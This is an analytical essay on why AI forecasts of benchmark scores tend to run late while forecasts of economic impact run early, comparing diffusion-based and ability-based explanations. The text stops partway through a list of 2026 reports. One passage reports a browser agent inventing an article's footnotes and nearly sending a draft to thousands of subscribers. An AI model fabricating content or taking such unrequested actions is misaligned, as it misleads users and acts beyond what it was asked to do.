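# Test scores and real-world effects: why some AI forecasts run late and others run early

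## The pattern in AI forecasts and how to measure a forecast's error

Researchers, economists, professional forecasters and AI company staff use surveys, tournaments and essays to predict what AI systems will be able to do and what will follow from it. Some of these forecasts are about test performance, such as the share of a set of mathematics problems that the best system will solve by the end of a year. Others are about the world outside the test, such as how many people will use AI, how much money it will earn, or how many jobs will remain in an occupation. Anyone who plans around AI has to combine the two kinds, so it matters whether they err in the same direction.

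A common claim is that AI systems pass tests sooner than people forecast and change the economy later than people forecast. The podcast host Dwarkesh Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, wrote that models become "more impressive at the rate the short timelines people predict", yet "more useful at the rate the long timelines people predict". (Timelines are estimates of how soon AI will match people at most kinds of work.) Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, quoted the sentence in its review of a survey of forecasts for 2025 and judged that the results largely supported it, with revenue as a possible counterexample. Ajeya Cotra, who studies AI forecasting, used the phrase "conventional wisdom" on her blog Planned Obsolescence for the idea that forecasters underestimate benchmark progress and overestimate practical usefulness, but her own forecasts for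 2025 had overestimated benchmark progress and underestimated usefulness.

Patel and Cotra make slightly different claims. Patel says the people who expect fast progress were right about how impressive AI would be, and the people who expect slow progress were right about how useful it would be. That could be true even if no one was too cautious about test scores. Cotra claims that forecasts typically err in a particular direction, which we can check against records of past forecasts.

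### Kinds of target and kinds of error

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems. FrontierMath, for example, consists of several hundred very hard mathematics problems whose answers a program can check. A forecast target is the quantity or event that a forecast is about. A score target is a result on a benchmark or another set test, such as a perfect mark at the International Mathematical Olympiad. An impact target is a quantity or event in the world outside tests.

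A late forecast predicted an outcome too late or too low, and an early forecast predicted it too soon or too high. Both words describe the forecast, not the technology, so when a forecast was late, AI was ahead of it. For jobs, where most forecasters expect AI to cause a fall, "too high" means too large a fall.

Impact targets come in at least five sorts:

- use, meaning the share of people or firms that have taken up AI, or the hours they spend with it;
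- revenue, meaning what customers pay the companies that sell it;
- working speed, where the change that AI causes in a person's speed or output goes by the name of uplift;
- employment, in one occupation or in the whole economy;
- economic output, in total or per hour worked.

A forecast's error on one of these measures is a poor guide to its error on another. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor report in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that 40% of US adults used generative AI in August 2024, but that this use took up only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours. A forecast for that month could have been too low on users and too high on hours. Employment is further removed still, because a tool that speeds up a job may not change the number of workers if customers then want more of the work. In slides on the World Bank's website, Narayanan gives each stage of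 a technology's spread its own measure: benchmarks for new methods, uplift studies for products, surveys for early adoption, and economic indicators for the stage at which organisations adapt.

*AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario in which AI companies automate their own research within about two years, was slightly late on revenue and early on how much AI would speed up research. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) reports that OpenAI's annualised revenue (one month's revenue times twelve) reached about $20 billion, against a forecast of $18 billion. It also reports that AI was speeding up AI software research less than the scenario had forecast, mainly because the group had since lowered its estimate of how much AI was helping at the start. By August 2026, the group's *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) put overall progress at roughly 70–90% of the scenario's pace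 and named public attention to AI as its largest error.

### Why the usual comparison misleads

The familiar evidence for the pattern compares forecasts that differ both in the ability they concern and in whether they predict test scores or real-world effects. Score forecasts mostly concern text, mathematics and code. The survey that Epoch AI reviewed had five benchmarks, covering machine-learning research, software repair, cybersecurity competitions, desktop computer use and mathematics, and a system can attempt all of them using only a computer. The impact forecasts that people remember mostly concern driving, medicine and whole jobs, such as the neural-network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's 2016 forecast about radiologists. If a forecast about mathematics problems is late and one about radiologists is early, we therefore cannot tell whether the difference lies between tests and effects or between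 mathematics and medicine.

Forecasting practice makes this worse. A forecasting question needs a resolution, a rule fixed in advance that settles the answer. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the need to avoid ambiguity drives forecasters towards narrow skills such as exam performance. They cite a question about "human-machine intelligence parity" on the forecasting site Metaculus, which depends on exam questions in mathematics, physics and computer science. Such tasks also suit AI. In Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), Cotra concedes that she chose her milestones for the year partly because they were easy to specify, and that this tilts them towards tasks that are easier for AI. Even so, her errors varied by ability. In August 2026, AI was well ahead of her forecasts in mathematics but roughly on track in logistics, which she tested with a child's birthday party and a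 wedding.

Benchmarks also cover only a small part of paid work. *Economic Evaluations of Language Models* (2026) attributes the uncertainty about AI's economic impact to a mismatch between benchmarks and economic tasks. Its own evaluation is based on records of how people use language models, but still covers only 143 "detailed work activities", or 6.9% of the total. Even when a benchmark tests the relevant skill, it can overstate how useful a system is. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a study in which an AI agent wrote code that worked, but people had to do significant work on its documentation, formatting and quality before a real project could use it.

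### Two views and four cells

On the target view, the direction of the error depends on whether someone forecasts a score or an impact. The view comes mainly from Narayanan and Kapoor, who distinguish the invention of AI methods, the innovation that turns them into products, and the adoption and diffusion of the technology, meaning its spread through users, firms and institutions. Methods can improve quickly, but they argue that diffusion takes decades and is slowest where mistakes are dangerous.

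On the ability view, whether a forecast runs late or early depends on the ability being forecast, for test scores and real-world effects alike. This view draws on Moravec's paradox, the observation that formal reasoning is easy to build into machines but human-level perception and movement are hard. In *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, Ege Erdil (2024) expects AI to automate abstract research, software engineering and much digital art before the work of plumbers, car mechanics or surgeons. He reasons that perception and movement have been evolving for far longer than abstract reasoning, so almost everyone is good at them, and that people judge a task easy when human performance at it varies little.

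Erdil's claim is about the order in which tasks are automated. It explains forecasting errors only if forecasters judge what is hard for AI by what is hard for humans. If they do, they will predict dates that are too late for mathematics and too early for household robots. Moravec's paradox, on which the claim rests, is less firmly established than its popularity suggests. AI as Normal Technology's *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* points out that nobody has checked it against evidence.

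Crossing the two distinctions gives four cells, and in each of them the two views imply a direction for the typical error.

| | Score target | Impact target |
|---|---|---|
| **Digital, easily checked ability** (mathematics, code) | *Example: share of competition problems solved.* Target view: late. Ability view: late. | *Example: revenue from coding tools.* Target view: early. Ability view: late. |
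| **Physical or high-stakes ability** (driving, medicine) | *Example: accuracy on a set of chest X-rays.* Target view: late. Ability view: early. | *Example: fall in the number of radiologists.* Target view: early. Ability view: early. |

The famous cases are in the top left and bottom right corners, where the ability view and the target view agree, so adding more of them cannot show which view is right. Cases in the other two corners can, because late forecasts of revenue from coding tools would support the ability view, while late forecasts of X-ray scores would support the target view.

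The lower row combines two different obstacles. Erdil's concern is physical skill and perception, while Narayanan and Kapoor's is danger. Reading a scan is high-stakes, but it isn't physical in the way plumbing is because the scan is a digital image, so forecasts about scans may err differently from forecasts about robots. Whole jobs also fit the rows badly. Legal work includes both sorting requests by area, which has clear right answers, and preparing filings, which doesn't, so a forecast about lawyers belongs partly to each row.

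### Would a better model have been enough?

The table shows the direction of each error but not its cause. An impact forecast may prove early because the model was not good enough or because something else stood in the way. We can separate these cases by asking whether a better model alone would have brought the forecast impact, with law, staffing and demand unchanged. If so, the model was probably missing an ability, which favours the ability view. Otherwise, the error suggests that the delay came from the many steps between a model and its effects, as the target view holds.

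Patel argues that sufficiently capable models would spread quickly. Firms hire people all the time, and he thinks a model with a skilled worker's abilities would be easier to take on than a new employee because it could read a company's messages and files in minutes. He dismisses slow diffusion as an explanation, calling it "cope" for missing capabilities, above all the ability to learn on the job. Narayanan and Kapoor disagree, citing the history of electricity. Factory owners gained little from electric power until they redesigned their buildings and reorganised work around it, and the productivity gains took decades to appear. Better dynamos alone would not have been enough. Narayanan and Kapoor also find that institutions that predict criminal risk or child maltreatment mostly use decades-old statistical techniques, although more complex methods have long existed.

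Whether a better model would be enough depends on how much better it is allowed to be, since a machine that could do everything people do could found its own firm and ignore the old one. A reasonable limit is a model that does the task in the forecast as well and as reliably as the people who do it now, including whatever they learn on the job. With that limit, the answer can differ between cases and even within a job. Epoch AI's *Where is my ten minute AGI* starts from time horizons, a measure by the evaluation organisation METR of the length of task, in skilled human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. It gives three main reasons why many tasks within those horizons remain unautomated. The estimates come from narrow domains, they depend strongly on reliability, and tasks come bundled together. A better model would fix narrowness and unreliability. Bundling is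 harder to classify, because a model that does one piece of a job perfectly leaves a person with the rest, and someone has to reorganise the work before any saving appears.

A sepsis prediction tool from the health-software company Epic seemed accurate in internal validation, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and swamped doctors with false alerts. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so the validation had overstated the tool's ability. The answer to the counterfactual question is therefore probably yes, even though the failure might look like the result of hospitals being slow to change.

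### The share of change foreseen

Direction alone does not show how wrong a forecast was. A simple measure of size is the share of change foreseen, the forecast change divided by the actual change from the same starting point:

S = (F − B) / (A − B)

A forecast's error can be measured by the share of the actual change it predicted, (F − B)/(A − B), where B is the starting value the forecasters had, F is their forecast and A is the actual outcome. A share of 1 means the forecast was exactly right, below 1 means it was late, and above 1 means it was early. Suppose the best score on a hypothetical benchmark is 20%, forecasters expect 50% in a year, and the result is 70%. They predicted 30 points of a 50-point rise, so the share is 0.6 and the forecast was late. If the result had been 40%, the share would have been 30/20, or 1.5, and the forecast would have been early.

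Some quantities grow by multiplying, as revenue and user numbers often do. For these, logarithms give a fairer figure:

S = log(F/B) / log(A/B)

Suppose revenue starts at $2 billion, the forecast is $8 billion and the outcome is $32 billion. In dollars, the forecasters predicted 6/30, or 0.2, of the growth. But they expected two doublings and four occurred, so the logarithmic share is 0.5, which better reflects how much of the growth they predicted.

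Economists have long compared forecasts with outcomes in this way. Henri Theil (1960), in *Forecasting in Its Relation to Government Policy-Making*, examined 134 Dutch government forecasts of 23 economic variables and found that the predicted changes averaged 70% of the actual ones. Forecasts that underestimated change, and so ran late, were normal in economics well before anyone forecast an AI benchmark score. An AI score that beats its forecast therefore needs no special explanation. Forecasts that predict real-world effects too soon are the more surprising part of the pattern.

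How far ahead a forecast is made also matters. *Time Span of Forecasts and Predictive Accuracy* (Victor Zarnowitz, 1967) found that underestimates made up about 44% of forecasts of US national output three or six months ahead, and about 55% of those nine to fifteen months ahead. Zarnowitz suggested that forecasters grow more cautious as they forecast further ahead, though he did not think the argument conclusive. One of his five sets of forecasts was too optimistic at every distance. A one-year forecast of a test score and a ten-year forecast of an occupation's decline therefore differ in time span as well as in target.

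Outdated starting values also distort the measured error. In the survey that Epoch AI reviewed, the starting figure for AI companies' revenue relied on OpenAI's number for August 2024, although the year-end figure was already higher. Theil dealt with this problem by measuring the forecast change from the value known at the time and the actual change from the corrected value. Suppose forecasters see a starting figure of $4 billion when the true figure is $5 billion, they forecast $12 billion, and the outcome is $20 billion. Measuring both changes from $4 billion gives a logarithmic share of 0.68, while Theil's method gives 0.79. The forecast is late by either measure, but the outdated starting value caused part of the apparent error.

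For a forecast of a date, comparing waiting times is simpler. The AI Futures Project does something similar with its "pace of progress" multiplier, where 0.5 means that actual progress is half as fast as in the scenario. When change is steady, a multiplier of 0.5 corresponds to a share of 2, which means the forecast was early.

The share is misleading when the forecast gets the direction of change wrong. Suppose an occupation employs 100,000 people, the forecast is a fall to 70,000, and the number rises to 105,000. The share is −30,000/5,000, or −6. If employment had risen only to 101,000, the share would be −30, which looks five times worse although the forecast was slightly closer to the truth. Theil and Zarnowitz both counted such cases separately, as turning-point errors, and it is sensible to do the same and report the forecast and actual changes side by side. The share is also misleading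 when the direction is right but employment hardly changes. A fall to 99,000 would give a share of 30, so the gap of 29,000 jobs is a better measure of the error.

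## The view that the outcome forecast decides

The case for the target view starts with the steps between a new AI method and a change in how people work. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor name these steps invention, innovation, adoption and diffusion. A review of the essay on Jotwell, a website where legal scholars recommend each other's work, gives a legal example: a developer releases a new model, a company builds a legal research tool with it, and law firms start to use the tool.

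Each stage has its own obstacles, and a better model removes only some of them. According to Narayanan's slides, herding around popular ideas limits new methods, and the gap between what a model can do and what it does reliably limits products. Early users have to learn the tools and, in dangerous work, meet safety requirements. After that, organisations, laws and norms have to change.

Slow adoption also slows innovation, because developers improve products by seeing them in use. Narayanan and Kapoor compare self-driving cars with AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. Both improved through rounds of practice and correction. This took a few hours for AlphaZero but more than two decades for the cars, because safety limited how much real driving developers could add in each round.

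In a September 2025 guide to the essay, published in their newsletter AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that AI's impacts would be gradual even if capabilities kept advancing rapidly. They found it strange that disappointment with OpenAI's GPT-5 had won them readers, since by their argument neither a weak release nor a breakthrough should change anyone's view of how fast the impacts will come.

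For forecasters, this means that reaching a target test score depends only on invention, while reaching a target for real-world impact depends on every stage. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that benchmarks measure progress in methods, but people mistake them for measures of applications. Their main example is the bar exam, which US lawyers must pass to practise. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10% of test takers. They think this reveals very little about its ability to practise law, because the exam gives too much weight to subject knowledge and too little to skills that are hard to test in a standard format. Language models are best at recalling and applying memorised information.

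Exams are a better guide to real-world ability in people than in AI systems, because people who pass have usually also spent years acquiring skills the exam does not test. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (Sühr, Dorner and colleagues, 2025) makes the general case against using human tests for AI. Narayanan and Kapoor treat the problem as one of construct validity, meaning whether a test measures what its designers intend. They also make the stronger claim that the easier a task is to measure with a benchmark, the less likely it is to resemble complex professional work. If they are right, benchmarked tasks are a skewed sample of the work that matters.

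### Why tests flatter AI

Cost is part of the reason benchmarks leave out the messier parts of real work. In Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026), the researcher Anson Ho argues that benchmark designers need tests they can run automatically, quickly and often, which restricts them to clean tasks with a definite end. OpenAI tried to be more realistic with GDPval, a set of 1,320 tasks based on real jobs. Each task takes an expert seven hours on average, and Ho estimates that the expert time alone cost about $700,000. Soon after the benchmark's release, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 matched industry experts on it, yet Ho saw only muted effects on the economy. Ho blames the benchmark, although slow adoption would produce the same gap.

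Researchers may have formed the habit of building simple tests when they expected little of AI. *The real reason AI benchmarks haven't reflected economic impacts* quotes Epoch AI's point that researchers working on language models in 2016 tended not to think of them as doing economically useful tasks, and so may have settled for cheap, simple proxies. If so, underestimating progress contributed to both halves of the familiar pattern, because it would have led researchers to expect low scores and to build tests that a system could pass without being able to do the job.

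Test designers also supply everything that a good answer requires, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor note that much of an organisation's knowledge is tacit rather than written down. An average score can hide unreliability too. An agent that gets each step of a task right 95% of the time would look excellent on a test of single steps, but if errors on different steps are independent, it would complete a 20-step task without a mistake only about 36% of the time. The Berkman Klein Center's *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) describes a paper, co-written by Kapoor and Narayanan, that proposes measuring reliability separately from accuracy because reliability lags behind.

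Developers then train towards the tests. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* cites Goodhart's law, which holds that a statistical measure becomes less trustworthy once people compete on it. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) calls the extreme case "benchmaxxing", where developers pursue high scores while their models lag in the abilities those scores are meant to reflect.

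This inflates scores more than it changes how models rank. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Compass and Certificate* discusses a case in which models scored lower on a new, harder test of the same task but kept their order. It concludes that a benchmark can rank models well even when its scores are a poor measure of their absolute ability, though heavy training towards a benchmark can spoil the ranking too. Someone who infers from a score of 80% that AI can do 80% of a job is relying on the absolute score, not the ranking.

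Even when combined, benchmarks leave gaps in their coverage of paid work. *Toward Agent Benchmarks That Reflect Human Work* reports that all the agent benchmarks in its comparison together covered 56.5% of work activities. In the interviews for *More than Marketing?* (2024), practitioners who choose models for real products repeatedly raised the gap between the task in a benchmark and the task they needed done, and they narrowed it by building their own tests.

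### Three tasks from one job

Ho did something similar and gave up automatic grading for more realistic tasks. In early 2026 he picked three tasks that Epoch AI's staff had done, spent 30 to 60 minutes getting AI agents to attempt each one, and judged whether he would use the result. He then estimated when AI would succeed.

| Task | Result | Chance of success by end of 2026 | Even chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
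| Rebuild the web interface for an economic model | Working site, wrong numbers, missing features | 10% | Late 2027 |
| Write a newsletter article from supplied data | Readable draft with too many errors to repair | 5% | Late 2028 or early 2029 |
| Move an article from Google Docs to two websites | Main text copied to one site, footnotes garbled | 10% | Mid-2028 |

For the first task, Ho gave Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, access to the original web page and the paper behind the model, which has more than forty parameters. The new site looked good, but many of its predictions were far from the real model's.

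For the second, Claude Opus 4.5 had to write up the survey of forecasts for 2025 that Ho had already reviewed for Epoch AI. Its first draft had no graphs, skipped some of the survey's questions, and gave no evidence for its explanation of why forecasters had underestimated progress on a cybersecurity benchmark. Ho made about forty comments over two rounds, which solved some problems but created others, and in the end felt it would be easier to start again.

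The third task is about two hours of dull work for a person. Claude's browser extension struggled even to copy the text. OpenAI's browser agent, ChatGPT Atlas, copied the main text but made up the footnotes. At one point its cursor hovered over the button that would have sent the draft to more than ten thousand subscribers.

Ho found the article easier than the web interface, but he expected AI to master the article later. Good writing is hard to measure, and he thought developers would put more effort into coding, which is more lucrative.

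This was a small trial. Ho chose and graded the tasks himself, and he acknowledged that more skilled users might get better results. Stronger models have since replaced the ones he used. The trial supports the claim that AI can match experts on realistic test tasks and still fail at real ones. It is weaker evidence for slow diffusion, because a better model would have fixed each failure without any change in law or organisation.

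Diffusion matters to Ho's view of his whole job. He did not expect to lose that job when AI could do all three tasks, because he would move on to other work. For example, if Claude learned to prepare better podcast questions than Epoch AI's staff, the staff would still have to ask good follow-up questions during the recording.

### How late scores and early impacts fit together

Narayanan and Kapoor explain why people expect impacts too soon, but they do not claim that people expect scores too late. They suspect that benchmarks have also made people too optimistic about methods, because each solved benchmark turns out to be a "false summit" with more work left to do. Their guide claims that technical progress is easier to predict than social effects. Its example is "What 2026 looks like", a 2021 essay by Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*. The essay was remarkably accurate about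 the technology, but its predictions about social effects mostly got the direction wrong, as Kokotajlo conceded.

The forecasts that run late need their own explanation, and a likely one is that people judge exponential progress by intuition. In Ho's figures, the best models in early 2026 had a time horizon of about six hours at a 50% success rate, and the trend was roughly two doublings a year. That implies a horizon of 1.5 hours a year earlier and 24 hours a year later. A forecaster who expected the past year's gain of 4.5 hours to repeat would have predicted 10.5 hours. That is about 0.8 of a doubling when the trend implies two, so the logarithmic share of change foreseen is only about 0.4. Forecasters who extend the trend avoid this error, so the explanation applies mainly to intuitive forecasts. Training towards a benchmark makes their error larger, because scores then rise faster than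 the underlying ability.

Impact forecasts run early because forecasters leave out steps. Ho describes the mistake as deciding that "job X is just doing Y" and then predicting when AI can do Y. Narayanan and Kapoor quote the sociologist Karen Levy on what truck drivers do besides driving. Drivers inspect the truck twice a day, keep refrigerated food at the right temperature, make repairs, deal with customers and paperwork, and often load and unload the freight. A forecast that the job will disappear once trucks drive themselves omits these tasks and the time that regulators and firms need. The guide adds that earlier technology has already captured many of the available gains, so AI often speeds up a part of the work that was not a bottleneck.

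The two errors can offset each other. Suppose a forecaster expects AI to reach a certain exam score in 2030 and assumes the effect on the profession will be immediate. AI reaches the score in 2028, but building products, testing them and reorganising the work take another three years, so the effect comes in 2031, a year later than forecast.

| | Forecast | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score reached | 2030 | 2028 | Two years late |
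| Time from score to impact | None | Three years | Three years left out |
| Impact | 2030 | 2031 | One year early |

The impact forecast looks quite good only because two larger errors partly cancel, so correcting just one of them makes the result worse. A forecaster who noticed that scores were arriving sooner than expected and moved the whole forecast earlier, to 2028, would be three years early on the impact instead of one.

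The arithmetic also limits the target view, which implies an early impact forecast only when the omitted steps take longer than the number of years by which the score forecast is late. If the steps had taken two years, the impact forecast would have been right, and if they had taken one, it would have been late. Some impacts, such as revenue from chatbot subscriptions, need few steps, so late revenue forecasts are compatible with the reasoning even though they break the simple pattern.

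### How far benchmarks stand for general progress

To account for the steps a benchmark leaves out, a forecaster has to know how much of the route to general AI it already covers. Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*, and Ege Erdil disagree about this. Lifland calls his approach "benchmarks + gaps". It begins with RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks from METR. He gave AI about an even chance of reaching the top scores on it by the end of 2025. He then listed the gaps between such a system and one that could make algorithmic progress in AI about five times faster. The system would have to handle longer tasks, weaker feedback and larger codebases, and become much cheaper or faster than people. After estimating how long each gap would take to cross, he thought it quite plausible that AI would cross them all by the end of 2028. *AI 2027* also forecasts general abilities from measured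 ones, and Lifland discusses its route from time horizons to superhuman coders and superintelligence in episode 50 of AXRP (2026), a podcast about AI risk.

Lifland therefore includes the missing steps, and the dispute is about how quickly AI will get through them. One critic replied that the gaps are, by definition, the skills nobody can measure well. Developers cannot easily improve what they cannot measure, so progress on the gaps should be slower than recent progress on benchmarks.

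Erdil's long timelines rest on a similar doubt. In Epoch AI's *Disagreements on AGI Timelines*, a discussion with his fellow researcher Matthew Barnett, he said his timelines were roughly three times as long as Barnett's. He suspects that general agency, the ability to pursue goals independently in varied situations, is a much harder problem than specialised reasoning. Lifland accepts that current benchmarks might be too far from general AI for their trends to be informative, but he would still extrapolate from them if he had to choose one method.

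Their records do not settle the matter, though they count more against Erdil. In *AI Timelines*, a dialogue from November 2023, Erdil set out his median scenario alongside the views of Ajeya Cotra and Kokotajlo. Erdil doubted benchmarks, but a later comment judged that AI had progressed substantially faster than in his scenario. The same comment judged that Kokotajlo's predictions for 2024 looked somewhat too aggressive.

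A better test may be why benchmark scores in different domains rise together. Epoch AI offers two explanations. Developers may work on each domain separately, for instance by buying training data for it, or models may have a general ability that improves everything at once. If the ability is general, skills that nobody measures should improve too, and Lifland is right to extrapolate. If developers are improving one domain at a time, those skills will fall behind, as Erdil expects.

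### Fast adoption and shallow use

The main objection to this view is that people have adopted generative AI unusually fast, which is hard to reconcile with AI taking decades to spread. A commenter from Epoch AI raised this objection in the discussion below the guide on AI as Normal Technology, citing AI revenue growth that is among the fastest ever while admitting that revenue is a flawed measure.

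Narayanan and Kapoor answer that "deployment is not diffusion". A company can give hundreds of millions of people a new capability almost instantly, but diffusion depends on how many of them use it, for how long and for what. Almost a year after OpenAI added "thinking" models, which work through a problem before answering, to ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of users used them on any given day. Narayanan and Kapoor also object to the claim that generative AI has spread faster than the personal computer, because it leaves out hours of use and the high price of a computer. They prefer to measure the share of working hours spent using generative AI, which in August 2024 was small enough to imply a labour productivity gain of less than one percentage point.

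The figure on thinking models is weaker evidence than it seems. Another reader of the guide replied that most everyday requests, such as recipes and polite emails, do not need these models, so people can use a chatbot heavily without them. The guide also reports that their use rose dramatically once GPT-5 began choosing the model automatically, so one product change removed an obstacle that had lasted about a year. That fits the claim that products matter as well as models, but a delay of about a year is much shorter than decades.

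Working hours are a better measure of depth, and later evidence on how people work also favours Narayanan and Kapoor. In August 2026 Epoch AI wrote that, according to its polling, people who use AI for work still mostly use it for only part of a task. Measures like these also make the target view easier to refute. A rapid rise in the share of working hours spent using AI, or in the share of whole tasks that people hand over, would clearly count against the view, even if its defenders could dismiss other signs of fast adoption as shallow.

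AI's slow effects so far may also be a poor guide to its later ones. *AI is Not Normal Technology* argues that gradual early impacts do not show that AI will follow the path of earlier technologies. Narayanan and Kapoor concede part of this, writing that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better successors. Even then, they expect obstacles outside the technology, such as regulation and slow organisational change, to keep limiting its effects.

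## The view that the kind of ability decides

On the target view, forecasts predict AI's real-world effects too early mostly because of firms, laws and working habits. On the ability view, the cause is the AI system itself. Some abilities are easier to build than people expect and others are harder, so a forecast about a given ability should err in the same direction whether it is judged by test scores or by market outcomes.

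The idea goes back to the roboticist Hans Moravec. In his 1988 book *Mind Children* he wrote that it was "comparatively easy" to make computers match adults at checkers or intelligence tests, but "difficult or impossible" to give them a one-year-old's perception and mobility. Early AI programs could already solve algebra and geometry problems, and many researchers had assumed that vision and common sense would soon follow. Herbert Simon, a founder of the field, predicted in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. No such machine existed by 1985, so slow diffusion can't explain why his forecast was early.

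Erdil has turned Moravec's observation into a rule about which abilities AI will gain first. He argues that a system's performance depends on computing power, data and algorithms. He estimates that the brain does the equivalent of 10^14 to 10^16 operations per second, or 10^23 to 10^25 over the billion seconds before age 30. Leading AI systems already match or exceed that and learn from far more data, so where people are still better, the brain must have better algorithms. Erdil expects this in skills that are old and mattered a great deal for survival, such as seeing and moving. AI should catch up first in skills that evolution has barely refined, provided there is enough data to make up for its weaker algorithms.

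Narayanan objects that the paradox only seems true because of the tasks researchers choose to discuss. In his essay on AI as Normal Technology, he points out that many tasks are easy for both people and computers, such as tic-tac-toe, or hard for both, such as predicting stock prices. Researchers find these uninteresting and leave them out, so the remaining tasks are bound to be easy for one and hard for the other. Computer vision was also a standard example of a hard ability until about 2012, when deep learning improved it dramatically, so a forecaster who trusted the paradox would have predicted that progress too late.

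Narayanan suspects that the real limit on AI reasoning may be a lack of feedback. A program can play millions of games of chess and immediately learn which ones it won, but nothing can instantly grade millions of legal arguments. Although he is a leading advocate of the target view, he explains this limit in terms of ability.

### Data and automatic checks

The modern version of the ability view relies less on evolution and more on how a model could learn the skill. Developers use reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a good mark. This works best when examples are plentiful and a program can do the marking. Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, says forecasters should not only extend past trends but also reason from factors such as the availability of data and the cost of this feedback.

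Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made a similar distinction in a February 2026 interview, Dwarkesh Podcast's *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. He expected AI to handle coding from start to finish within a year or two. Most of his remaining doubts about the technology were about tasks that are hard to verify, such as planning a mission to Mars or writing a novel, though he thought models were already carrying skills over from checkable tasks to uncheckable ones.

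Erdil expects AI to automate novel writing early, because there is abundant text to learn from and writing is a recent human skill. Amodei doubts this, and the evidence so far favours his view. In August 2026 Cotra still described AI agents' writing as poor, and Ho had expected AI to master writing a newsletter article later than building a web interface, because good writing is hard to measure.

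Using a computer as an office worker does is another hard case. In 2025 two Anthropic researchers told Patel that by the end of 2026 an AI agent would be able to do a person's taxes, including gathering the receipts and emailing people for invoices. In *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, Patel (2025) bet against them and gave even odds of AI doing his small business's taxes by 2028. He argued that an agent might have to work for two hours before anyone could tell whether it had succeeded, and that the internet has far less data on people using software than text. Amodei agreed in early 2026 that computer use was holding back deployment, although scores on OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks, had risen from about 15% to 65–70% in little more than a year.

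If the ability view is right, such abilities should lag on tests as well as in the market. Two benchmarks that Epoch AI's researchers discussed on its podcast fit this prediction. In MirrorCode, an AI system receives a program's documentation and a working copy, but not the source code, and must write a program that behaves identically. It can compare the two programs' outputs any number of times. Tom Adamczewski, who developed the benchmark, intended it to be very hard, but models solved many of the tasks before its release. One solved task was to rebuild a program of about 16,000 lines, which he guessed would take an unaided engineer several weeks.

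The Remote Labor Index uses real freelance jobs, mostly with visual or multimedia results, and people grade the work. At the time of the podcast, models were far from doing these jobs well. One model, asked to draw the Superman logo, produced an unrecognisable blob. Both benchmarks are score targets, so the target view doesn't explain the difference. But Adamczewski's underestimate is the only forecast here. The Remote Labor Index shows that progress was slow, but not that anyone had expected more.

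### Ten forecasts for 2026

Cotra's forecasts allow a closer comparison, because one person made the same kind of forecast about five abilities on the same day. In January 2026, on Planned Obsolescence, she chose two milestones for each ability, one that she thought AI had about an 80% chance of reaching by the end of the year and a harder one at about 20%. She scored all ten on 13 August, with help from two AI models (Planned Obsolescence, 2026).

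| Ability | Milestone at about 80% | 13 August | Milestone at about 20% | 13 August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad | Reached | Write a paper fit for a top journal or conference | Ambiguous |
| Game play | Play a game like Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old | Reached | Match a top player at Slay the Spire 2, a new card game | Not reached |
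| Game design | Make a two-hour visual novel as good as the worst ones on sale | Probably reached | Make a ten-hour text adventure as good as an acclaimed one | Not reached |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute story from one paragraph | Close | Make a ten-minute film that could pass for a festival entry | Not reached |
| Logistics | Organise a child's birthday party for about 20 | Unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 | Far off |

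Cotra judged AI to be well ahead of her forecasts in mathematics, a bit ahead in game play and game design, and roughly on track in video and logistics. Overall, she thought AI was reaching milestones 30–50% faster than she had predicted. The counts are consistent with that. Her odds implied that AI would reach about five of the ten milestones by the end of December. By 13 August, 60% of the period had passed, so at an even pace she would have expected three. AI had reached four, if the mathematics paper counts.

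AI agents had done the part of Cotra's paper milestone that a program can check, but it was unclear whether they could do the part that needs a reader's judgement. In 2025 every model had failed the Olympiad's hardest problem, but in July 2026 several AI systems achieved perfect scores. AI agents had also answered more than a dozen open research questions with results that formal proof checkers verified. Cotra was ready to call the paper milestone beaten until several people told her that AI agents could not explain their research well enough to write the paper. She decided that it was beaten "in spirit".

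In logistics, by contrast, Cotra thought AI could handle every component of a birthday party, yet she could find no one using it to organise a whole one. She was sure no AI had planned a wedding from start to finish, since the commercial incentive was obvious and she would have heard of it. She expected weak reliability and judgement to matter a great deal in a project of that size.

The order fits the ability view, and so does Cotra's software forecast, because Planned Obsolescence (2026) reported within weeks that it looked much too conservative. But under the ability view, the hard abilities should have fallen behind her forecasts, and none of the five clearly did. Cotra may have allowed for the difficulty of weddings when she gave them 20%. None of the milestones requires a robot, so they test the modern version of the view and not Moravec's original one.

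Cotra also settled the questions differently. She used an exam for the Olympiad milestone, but for logistics she looked for evidence that someone had actually done it. She allowed that AI agents might already be able to plan a party, but only with more setup and expense than a child's party is worth. If so, the ability exists and a product is missing, which fits the target view.

Later reports bear on three of the five abilities.

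- **Game play.** In September OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra finished the puzzle game Portal on its own in 24 hours, at a cost of $571, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra model autonomously completes Portal in 24 hours*. Portal is an old game with many published guides, though, and Cotra had specified Slay the Spire 2 partly because there would be less about it to memorise.
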